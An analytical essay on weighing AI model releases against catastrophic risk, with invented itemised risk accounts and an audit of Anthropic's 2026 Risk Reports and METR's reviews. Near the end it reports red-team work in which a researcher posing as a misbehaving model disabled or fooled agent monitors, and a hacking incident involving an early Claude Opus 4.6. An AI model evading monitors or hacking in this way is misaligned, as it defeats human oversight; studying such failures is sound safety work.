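This example assumes that attackers don't move between models. If they had all moved to the weakest model at the start, 1,000 of their 5,000 attempts would have got through, and the other companies' decision would have made no difference. So the size of the danger depends on how easily attackers switch, which is the hardest thing for the companies to measure.

Some evidence suggests that competition is already weakening standards. The Future of Life Institute's July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions that depend on competitors. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but seven outside experts graded the companies, giving Anthropic a C+ overall and failing xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A standard set by the least careful companies would therefore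 be far lower than today's best practice.

But some companies have become stricter despite competition. OpenAI now requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models, although the monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Both decisions show that a company can accept a disadvantage its rivals may avoid, but not how long it will do so. Anthropic's pause is also too recent to show whether rivals will follow or take its customers.

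Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how each of them does it, and he rejects the idea that this risk is fixed. If he is right, a rival's weak safeguards are a reason to press the rival to improve and a poor reason to copy it.

### When an equally capable open model changes the answer

A serious objection is that strict safeguards can hinder legitimate users without stopping attackers. For example, a filter on biology questions also blocks some researchers, but attackers can avoid it if anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter.

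The claim is strongest when the rival's weights are public. The company can then download the model, remove any safeguards and run the same tests on it as on its own, instead of guessing at its capability. The rival also can't recall the weights once they are released. If the rival instead serves the model from its own computers, it could strengthen its safeguards later, which would make other companies' safeguards matter again.

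The argument is strongest when applied to protection against theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, which is the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's clause on security. The thief may still learn valuable training methods from the stolen model, but that is mostly a commercial loss.

For misuse, the reply holds if nearly all attackers know about the open model and can run it. If 95 of the 100 groups in the earlier example knew about it and 95% of those could use it, about 90 would already have help. The company's safeguards would then matter for only about ten groups, and the benefit to legitimate researchers might outweigh the added danger. That would be a net-benefit claim, because the total risk would still rise slightly. The company would also need to show that attackers gain nothing extra by combining the two models.

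However, besides refusing requests, safeguards on a closed model create a record of who asked for what. Anthropic caught the scientists it blocked because they were using its own service, and it could not have monitored them if they had been running an open model on their own computers. A developer could remove the filters and still keep this monitoring.

The argument that rival models already pose the same risk doesn't work for loss of control. An unguarded open model gives a company no reason to stop monitoring its own model, because either one could escape human control.

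The argument from open models is also usually premature for a new frontier model, because the newest closed models can do things that no open-weight model can do yet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period before offensive hacking ability becomes widely available. During this period, safeguards on the leading models keep some dangerous abilities away from attackers. The argument will often be better support for relaxing the safeguards on last year's model than for releasing this year's.

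## Combining the parts into one verdict

A company can estimate every effect of a release separately and still not know whether the total risk goes up or down. In the three-option example, the analysts gave only totals. Compared with no release, general release lowered the five-year risk by 0.2 percentage points and restricted release by 0.3. An itemised account shows which estimates produce those totals, so a critic can dispute one estimate without rejecting the rest.

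### An itemised account

Every number in this account is invented. Each is the percentage-point change in the five-year chance of a catastrophe from deploying the model rather than keeping it inside the company. A plus sign means added risk.

| Effect | General release | Range for general release | Restricted release | General minus restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | +0.10 | +0.02 to +0.50 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
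| Misalignment | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.50 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Acceleration of AI development | +0.15 | −0.10 to +0.60 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Defence | −0.30 | −0.50 to −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Safety research | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Lead | −0.10 | −0.40 to +0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | −0.20 | | −0.30 | +0.10 |

Rival models reduce the effects counted in other rows, because the release adds less misuse if attackers already have a similar model and less defence if defenders do. They don't have their own row, since their existence isn't an effect of the release.

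General release adds 0.20 points more risk than restricted release does, and removes only 0.10 points more. It is therefore 0.10 points worse than restricted release, but 0.20 points better than no release. To rank general release above restricted release through defence alone, the company would have to show that general release adds more than 0.15 points of defence, over three times its estimate.

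The central values have to be averages of all the values the analysts think possible, weighted by probability. Using the most likely values instead can give the total the wrong sign, as in the earlier example of a release with a 10% chance of adding 6 points.

### How far the total could be off

Adding up the ends of the six ranges usually overstates the uncertainty in the total. Here the favourable ends add up to −1.27 and the unfavourable ends to +1.75, but the total reaches +1.75 only if all six values are at their unfavourable ends. If each has an independent 5% chance of being that bad, the chance that all six are is one in 64 million.

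Analysts can combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* describes. For general release, the unfavourable ends lie 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30 points from the central values. Combining these gives 0.85, so the top of the range is +0.65. The same calculation for the favourable ends puts the bottom at −0.69. Both figures are approximate, because the rule is for standard deviations and these ranges are lopsided.

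A shared assumption can make the errors dependent. Suppose the company assumes nobody will steal the model, but someone does. Misuse rises to +0.50, defence shrinks to −0.05 because attackers now have the same tool, and the lead turns into a loss of +0.20. With the other rows unchanged, this one event moves the total from −0.20 to +0.75. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would be −1.03 to +1.30.

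Some errors offset each other. If the model is better at finding software flaws than the company thought, both misuse and defence grow. Analysts therefore need to state which assumptions the rows share and the direction of each one's effect. They can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total thousands of times with linked random values. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this method along with copulas, which describe mathematically how variables move together. When analysts don't know how the errors are linked, they can calculate bounds on the result with methods reviewed in a Sandia National Laboratories report led by Scott Ferson.

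Better evidence about a single row may not narrow the range much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* simulated nine attack scenarios and found that all the factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The spread also grew in almost every scenario as the assumed AI capability rose.

The people or systems that supply the estimates may also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, the average of three forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones, so a company gains little by asking three AI models instead of one to fill in its account.

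Links between errors change the range but leave the average total at −0.20. Since the net-risk claim is about the probability of catastrophe, the average determines whether the company should believe it. The range shows how much the company might still learn.

### Two published models of the choice

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between restricted and general release more formally. In it, a laboratory decides when defenders and attackers get a new AI model. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. If both get the AI model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first helps them because attackers have only the previous generation for a while. Under these assumptions,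 early access for defenders is better than both public release and withholding the AI model from everyone.

That result supports the ranking in the invented account, at least for software flaws. However, Landolt and colleagues took their capability estimates from a panel of language models, and those models may make the same errors.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reaches a less settled answer for models with published weights. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere, and they may more often be defenders than well-funded attackers. Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions. Early access for defenders comes out slightly ahead with his illustrative starting values. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication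 with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on which values the analyst allows. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. An analyst can therefore influence the verdict by choosing the ranges, before estimating anything.

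Commey also shows why a long head start may help defenders little. If defenders need two years on average to put a model to use and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance of getting a defence in place first. Even an unlimited head start would raise that chance only to 11.1%.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

The ranges cover doubts that the analysts thought of. The argument itself may also have a flaw that nobody noticed, such as a missing row. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

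P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster occurs, and A means that the argument is sound. In the earlier safety-case example, the same formula raised the estimated risk from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

Even careful arguments in physics can have serious flaws. Before an American particle collider started up, a safety report argued that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the stars, so similar collisions in a machine were safe. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only observe a planet that had survived. The corrected analysis still found that the risk was tiny, but the original argument had not established this.

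The same correction applies to the general release. If there is an 80% chance that the company's argument is sound, and the expected change is +1.0 points if it isn't, then:

0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × (+1.0) = +0.04

The release now raises the expected risk slightly. Under the same two assumptions, restricted release still lowers it slightly (−0.04), and would lower it further if the company could limit the damage by withdrawing access.

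A 20% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. If each of the six rows has an independent 4% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The +1.0 figure is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues say their correction raises estimates only because the probabilities they study are extremely low, so almost any other value would be higher. An error in a net change could make the estimate either too high or too low.

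There are still reasons to expect bad surprises to be larger than good ones. If the risk without a release is 3.2%, the release can't lower it by more than 3.2 points, but it could raise it by much more. A company is also more likely to act on an argument that errs in favour of release than on one that errs against it. A company that rejects the +1.0 figure can argue for a different one. If the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, general release stays favourable as long as that figure is below +0.80.

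The company can also reduce the chance of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each has a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%, and the corrected total is about −0.15. Two arguments that both assume fast patching would not count as independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team estimate the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with the teams criticizing each other's work over several rounds.

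### The unilateralist's curse

A mistaken approval by one developer can undo the caution of all the others. If five developers have similar models whose release would be harmful, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving release, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even if everyone is unbiased and trying to serve the common good, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The unilateralist's curse matters most for harms that a single release can cause, such as giving attackers a tool they lacked. If all five developers rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, the chance falls back towards 20%.

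A developer can correct for this by asking what its estimate would mean if every other developer had decided against release. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, true effects average zero and vary as much as the errors in estimating them. With four decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is favourable by more than one standard deviation. If one standard deviation is 0.4 points, each developer should release only if it estimates a reduction in risk of more than 0.4 points, so an estimate of −0.20 wouldn't be enough.

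Developers can also share their evidence or let a group decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and they kept to it until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Group decisions carry a corresponding risk, because a single member with a veto can block something good.

Critics think the curse is overrated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, he probably went against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that strong pressure to conform may have made independent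 action too rare in the past. AI companies are under commercial pressure to release, so excessive caution is less likely to be their main problem.

### Errors that favour release

Some mistakes can make almost any release look better than it is. The last column shows the error each one would cause in the invented total for general release.

| Error | What the company does | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
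| Counting a benefit twice | Credits the lead with 0.08 points of safety research that already has its own row | −0.08 |
| Crediting ordinary benefits as risk reduction | Adds 0.10 points for better medical care | −0.10 |
| Comparing certain harms with hoped-for benefits | Uses the low end for each harm and the central value for each benefit | −0.37 |
| Reasoning towards a commercially wanted answer | Shifts each of six estimates by 0.05 points in favour of release | −0.30 |

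To find double counting, an auditor can ask what would happen to the other benefits if one failed. For example, if failed safety research would remove most of the lead's value, the two rows probably describe the same benefit.

Ordinary benefits are a good reason to release a model, but they don't belong in a calculation of net catastrophic risk. Commey includes gains such as privacy and competition because he is comparing overall welfare. In his model, controlled access is best in 31.5% of cases when those gains are small and in only 6.5% when they are large. A company that used his ranking to support a net-risk claim would be counting privacy as protection from catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids this by reporting ordinary benefits and catastrophic risk separately, so readers can decide whether a trade between them is worth it. Under one of its policies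 for slowing development, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

Commercial bias may be the hardest error to detect, because each change it causes can be small enough to look like ordinary judgement. Six downward shifts of 0.05 points each turn a true total of +0.10 into −0.20. Ord and colleagues warn that modellers who want a particular result tend to reach it, and that this is true of protesters as well as promoters.

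Critics can make all these mistakes in reverse. Someone who uses the central value for each harm and the least favourable value for each benefit gets +0.45. A fair comparison uses the same standard of evidence in every row.

### Who has to prove what

When the average is −0.20 and the range runs from −0.69 to +0.65, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof, because the company can't show with much confidence that the release lowers risk, and its critics can't show that it raises risk.

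*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring companies that build or deploy high-risk AI to present evidence that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Such a rule needs agreed limits, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers don't apply consistent ones. It also warns that safety cases become less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

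Others want evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes opponents of California's SB 1047, including Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, calling for policy based on science and evidence. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

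An itemised account may be falsely precise, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model, and any choice implies some view of the risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point and argues that higher stakes should lower the amount of evidence needed to take a danger seriously. It gives the example of the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. The obvious objection is that someone could block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

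Developers have already let doubt count against a model in a limited way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI turned on extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either had reached the dangerous level. It still released both models.

Some proposals concern who has to prove fault after harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability, under which victims wouldn't need to prove negligence, because outsiders can't get the evidence held by the companies. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate by itself, and in some respects perverse, because society relies on the developers to discover the risks. If the harm kills millions, liability also comes too late to help most of the victims.

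A comment on *Reframing the burden of proof* raises the main objection to strict rules, which is that they might stop a responsible developer and leave the field to less responsible ones. This is the argument from a lead again, and it needs its own evidence. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof for the net-risk claim on the company, which is making the claim and holds most of the evidence. The company shouldn't have to prove the claim conclusively, but it should at least show that its average stays negative after the corrections for a faulty argument and for other developers' decisions. Anyone who claims that withholding the model is safer should support that with evidence too.

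### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A company that trusts its estimate of −0.20 points may still do better to wait. Suppose there is a 60% chance that general release would lower risk by 0.60 points and a 40% chance that it would raise risk by 0.40, for an average change of −0.20. If the company waits three months, it will learn which is true, but the delay will cut the possible benefit to 0.50 points. Releasing only in the good case then gives an average change of 0.6 × (−0.50), or −0.30 points. Waiting is better unless the delay would remove more than about 44% of the benefit.

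*Metis AI* (2026) summarises economists' work on this advantage. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value in 1974, and Dixit and Pindyck compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. The advantage is smaller if the company can easily undo the release. It disappears if the company learns nothing while waiting, or would release the model whatever it learned.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a deployment that can't be reversed, and open-weight models may be close to the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back what users have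 learned or rivals have copied.

Some problems appear only in wide use, so waiting won't reveal them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by waiting and learning from use. In its model, regulators protect best against the worst case by limiting how fast a company can scale up and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. The company can still learn from use under such a limit, without committing itself to a scale it can't reverse.

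Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay has risks too. He compares launching AI that far surpasses people to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and such AI might cure ageing. If it raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would increase life expectancy even at a risk of universal death just below 97%. This argument is about the net benefit to people now alive, and it provides no evidence that launching lowers the risk of catastrophe.

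Some of his other points do bear on catastrophic risk. A pause could move development to less careful groups or into secret military projects. It could let computing power pile up, so that progress is more explosive when the pause ends. It could also prolong dangers that better AI would have reduced. Gan writes that a pause in development removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but not the danger from models already in use.

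Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit at the other end of the debate from Bostrom, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than his 97% figure implies. He favours moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when developers can test the actual system. He thinks the decision should depend on test results rather than a fixed date.

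If catastrophic risk is the only consideration, a company should delay a release for as long as each month of safety work removes more risk from the release than the delay adds elsewhere. Suppose a release carries a 2% risk, safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a month, and waiting adds 0.03 percentage points a month because software flaws stay unfixed. The first month of work removes 0.10 points, so waiting is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the release risk has fallen to 0.6%, because another month's work would then remove only 0.03 points. The calculation depends on how much risk safety research removes, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

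Restricted release reduces the defence lost by delaying general release. In the invented example, it provides 0.25 of the 0.30 points of defence that general release would, while the company learns whether public access would be worth the additional risk.

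## Auditing a published claim, with Anthropic's 2026 risk reports as the case

Anthropic published two full Risk Reports in 2026, in February and August, and each ends with a judgement on whether the company's benefits justify its risks. Neither judgement is based on an itemised account like the one for the invented release, so an auditor has to work out what Anthropic is claiming before checking whether it is true.

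### What the policy requires

The rules are in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists that version as current.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and a risk-benefit determination. Finally, it must disclose noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described.

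The policy doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against risks, what unit of measurement to use, or which alternatives Anthropic has to consider, such as delay or restricted release.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

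Anthropic's policy requires the extra analysis of competitors, benefits and advocacy only if Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high. Anthropic rated its own risks as low or very low in both 2026 reports, so this requirement doesn't seem to have applied to either. But a net-risk claim depends on the benefits at every level of risk, because a release that adds 0.01 percentage points of risk and removes none still makes a catastrophe more likely.

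At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report violations of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, so the company could pass it after badly underestimating a risk.

### What the two reports conclude

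The February determination is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic says that the risks are low for each of its main threats, with the acceleration of AI development as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". In the second, it says that its development and deployment so far pass a "societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do "potentially beneficial" things. (The second sentence begins "while we believe" and never reaches a main clause, so a qualification may have dropped out in editing.)

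About four pages on benefits come before it. Anthropic says it puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, makes safety practices easy enough for competitors to adopt, and informs the public and lawmakers about AI. Its examples include Petri, a free tool for testing models' behaviour, and its support for California's SB 53. It gives numbers for only two of the benefits: nonprofits get discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's research connectors, which link Claude to scientific literature, in the previous 28 days.

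Anthropic reaches the same verdict in its August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company still thinks its models' benefits to society outweigh the risks it has identified. The list of benefits had grown by then, and Mowshowitz's summary of it includes the restricted release of Mythos Preview, limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, strong safeguards, support for state safety laws, research on models' character and welfare, and publication of the company's own failures.

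Both verdicts concern net benefit, not net risk. In February, Anthropic was unsure whether accelerating AI raises or lowers risk overall. In the invented account of a general release, acceleration made up half of the added risk. A company that doesn't know whether such a large effect raises or lowers risk can't show that it lowers risk overall, and Anthropic doesn't claim in its reports to have shown this.

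Anthropic makes the stronger, net-risk claim elsewhere, for example in its policy's argument against pausing unilaterally. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the theory that it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Anyone who cites the Risk Reports as support for that theory is using a net-benefit claim to defend a net-risk claim.

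### The comparison case

The February report compares Anthropic staying at the frontier with Anthropic ceasing to be a frontier company and losing "a hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. This is close to Amodei's comparison with a world without Anthropic, and no one can use it to decide whether to release a particular model. Anthropic could also have delayed a model, restricted it or kept it for internal use, but the report doesn't compare the company's choices with any of these.

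The determination also covers all of Anthropic's development and deployment "to date" as a whole. Suppose a company has released five models. Four of them each lowered the five-year risk by 0.05 points, and the fifth raised it by 0.15 points. Together, they lowered it by 0.05 points, so the company passes a test of its whole record even though it should have held the fifth model back.

Anthropic has also used "absolute risk" in two ways. In the current policy, it means the risk left over after Anthropic's safeguards. In the February report, it meant the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If one company's models carry an independent 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, its absolute risk is 0.4% under the policy. With five such companies, the February definition gives about 2%. An auditor who compares February's ratings with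 August's has to check which definition each rating uses.

Anthropic has a comparison case for the company's existence but none for deploying a model. An auditor can't fix this by checking the report's evidence more carefully, because Anthropic would first have to say what it could have done instead.

### Which benefits need a release, and which lower catastrophic risk

The table lists the main benefits from the two reports, with a judgement on whether each needs a general release and whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic might dispute some of these judgements.

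| Benefit | Does it need a general release? | Would it lower catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts for nonprofits | Yes | Hardly |
| Tools for scientists | Partly, since Anthropic could vet laboratories | In some fields, such as vaccine research |
| Safety methods that others can copy | No | Yes, if other developers adopt them |
| Research on dangerous behaviour in models | No | Yes, if people act on it |
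| Advice to lawmakers | Not directly | Yes, if it leads to laws that work |
| Mythos Preview for defenders first | No | Yes, if they repair the dangerous flaws |
| Limits on surveillance and weapons | No | Possibly, if customers don't go elsewhere |
| Strong safeguards | No | Only if others copy them |

Anthropic's safeguards are a doubtful entry on a list of benefits, because the risk ratings already describe the danger that remains after safeguards. Listing them would count them twice, so they belong there only to the extent that other developers copy them.

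Mythos Preview is also an odd entry, because Anthropic achieved whatever good came of it by withholding the model from the public. That supports the claim that Anthropic makes careful decisions, but it would be a strange argument for general release.

Anthropic argues that developing widely used models gives it credibility it would otherwise lack when advising lawmakers. That may be true, but older models can provide the same credibility. Anthropic also could have told the public about Model 2 without releasing it.

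Most of the benefits that could prevent a catastrophe require Anthropic only to have a frontier model. The benefits that most clearly need a general release have the least to do with catastrophe. Anthropic could reply that sales to the public pay for all the other benefits. This is the argument from a lead, and it needs an estimate of how much revenue the new model adds and what Anthropic would cut without that revenue. Neither the February determination nor the summaries of the August one contain such an estimate.

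### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can confirm that many of the benefits exist by reading the safety research, trying the testing tools and looking up Anthropic's positions on state bills. But they mostly can't find out how much any of this lowered the risk.

Influence on the law is one of the easier examples to check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A lawyer could compare the frameworks with the laws to see what legislators borrowed. It is harder to tell whether legislators would have written similar rules without Anthropic, and harder still to tell what the rules prevented.

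As further evidence, Amodei says that companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice after a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He tells new recruits to give the companies they turned down this explanation. So far, this is only the chief executive's account of his own company's influence. An auditor could check it by asking the other companies when and why they adopted each practice.

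Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has many more numbers than the February determination. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, writes in its foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day.

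These figures are specific enough to check, but they measure activity rather than changes in risk. The count of flaws covers those that defenders found, and repair records for open-source software show that far fewer may be fixed. A quicker situation report might help contain an outbreak, but it might make no difference if the outbreak team is waiting for laboratory results anyway. To connect either figure to catastrophic risk, Anthropic would have to measure a later result, such as flaws repaired in power grids or days saved before health workers isolate a patient.

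So outsiders could verify much of what Anthropic did, but very little of what difference it made.

### What would reverse the conclusion

In February, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't regard its place at the frontier as "something to be preserved at all costs", and that its argument might have to rely more on the benefits section if risks rose. It didn't say what level of risk would change the conclusion.

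By the time of the August report, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, corrected the February rating for known kinds of weapons and disclosed a series of safety failures, but the verdict stayed the same. That could be reasonable if the benefits far outweighed the risks to begin with, but readers have no way of knowing how large the margin was.

Suppose the benefits of a company's models lower catastrophic risk by 0.05 points, while their dangers added 0.02 points in February and 0.08 in August. The net effect went from lowering risk by 0.03 points to raising it by 0.03. Someone who reads only that the risk went from "very low" to "low" wouldn't notice this reversal.

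Amodei's November essay comes closest to giving a condition for stopping. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This condition depends on what the company believes, so outsiders cannot observe when it has been met. The policy behind the reports is also flexible, which bothers Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and notes that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

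Eadicicco reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general releases, which shows that the company can change course. An auditor would learn more if Anthropic published which estimate had changed and what would have to improve before releases resume. At present, no published result would clearly reverse the determination.

### What METR found

The policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and leaves so much out of its public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. METR has nevertheless reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times.

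The practice began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR published two reviews of a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, one for each version of the report it received (METR, 2026). In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

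METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had rated that risk as very low, chiefly because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough to show whether it could, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

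A survey of 16 people can miss a minority view. If one researcher in ten thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The dissenters might also be the people who had pushed the model hardest. However, METR objected to the argument for the rating, and the rating could still be correct even if its support is weak.

The review had some effect, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the planned changes, so readers could compare the two. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned how weak the first argument was.

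METR's two reviews of the August report had very different terms. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions.

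For the section on automated research, METR also had the private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

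That disagreement could affect Anthropic's obligations. If METR means the policy's threshold for automated AI research, a model that crosses it would count as "highly capable". Anthropic would then have to get outside review of a heavily redacted report, and its promises to delay in certain competitive situations could apply. Two weeks after the review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its share listing.

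None of METR's reviews assessed the benefits. They covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so they also left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A full outside review under the policy wouldn't necessarily fill this gap. At least one reviewer would receive each section, but reviewers only have to address whether the information is adequate, how sound the analysis is, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could object to the benefits section but wouldn't have to assess it.

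So experts have given Anthropic's risk estimates some scrutiny, but outside reviewers have not assessed the benefits side of its cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz, a commentator without inside access, did review the benefits Anthropic presented in August. He found some merit in several but thought they fell far short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic.

### What a sound audit needs

Access determines which mistakes an auditor can find. In spring 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and the work produced two findings that nobody could have learned from a written report. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR 2026, June progress report). METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could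 also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

Even preparing material for outsiders can expose errors. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that their first search for hacking incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was the main model in the February Risk Report, so Anthropic had assessed the model's danger without knowing about the incident.

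The incident may be weak evidence about the model's aims, since the test had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. It is better evidence about how thorough the first search was. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

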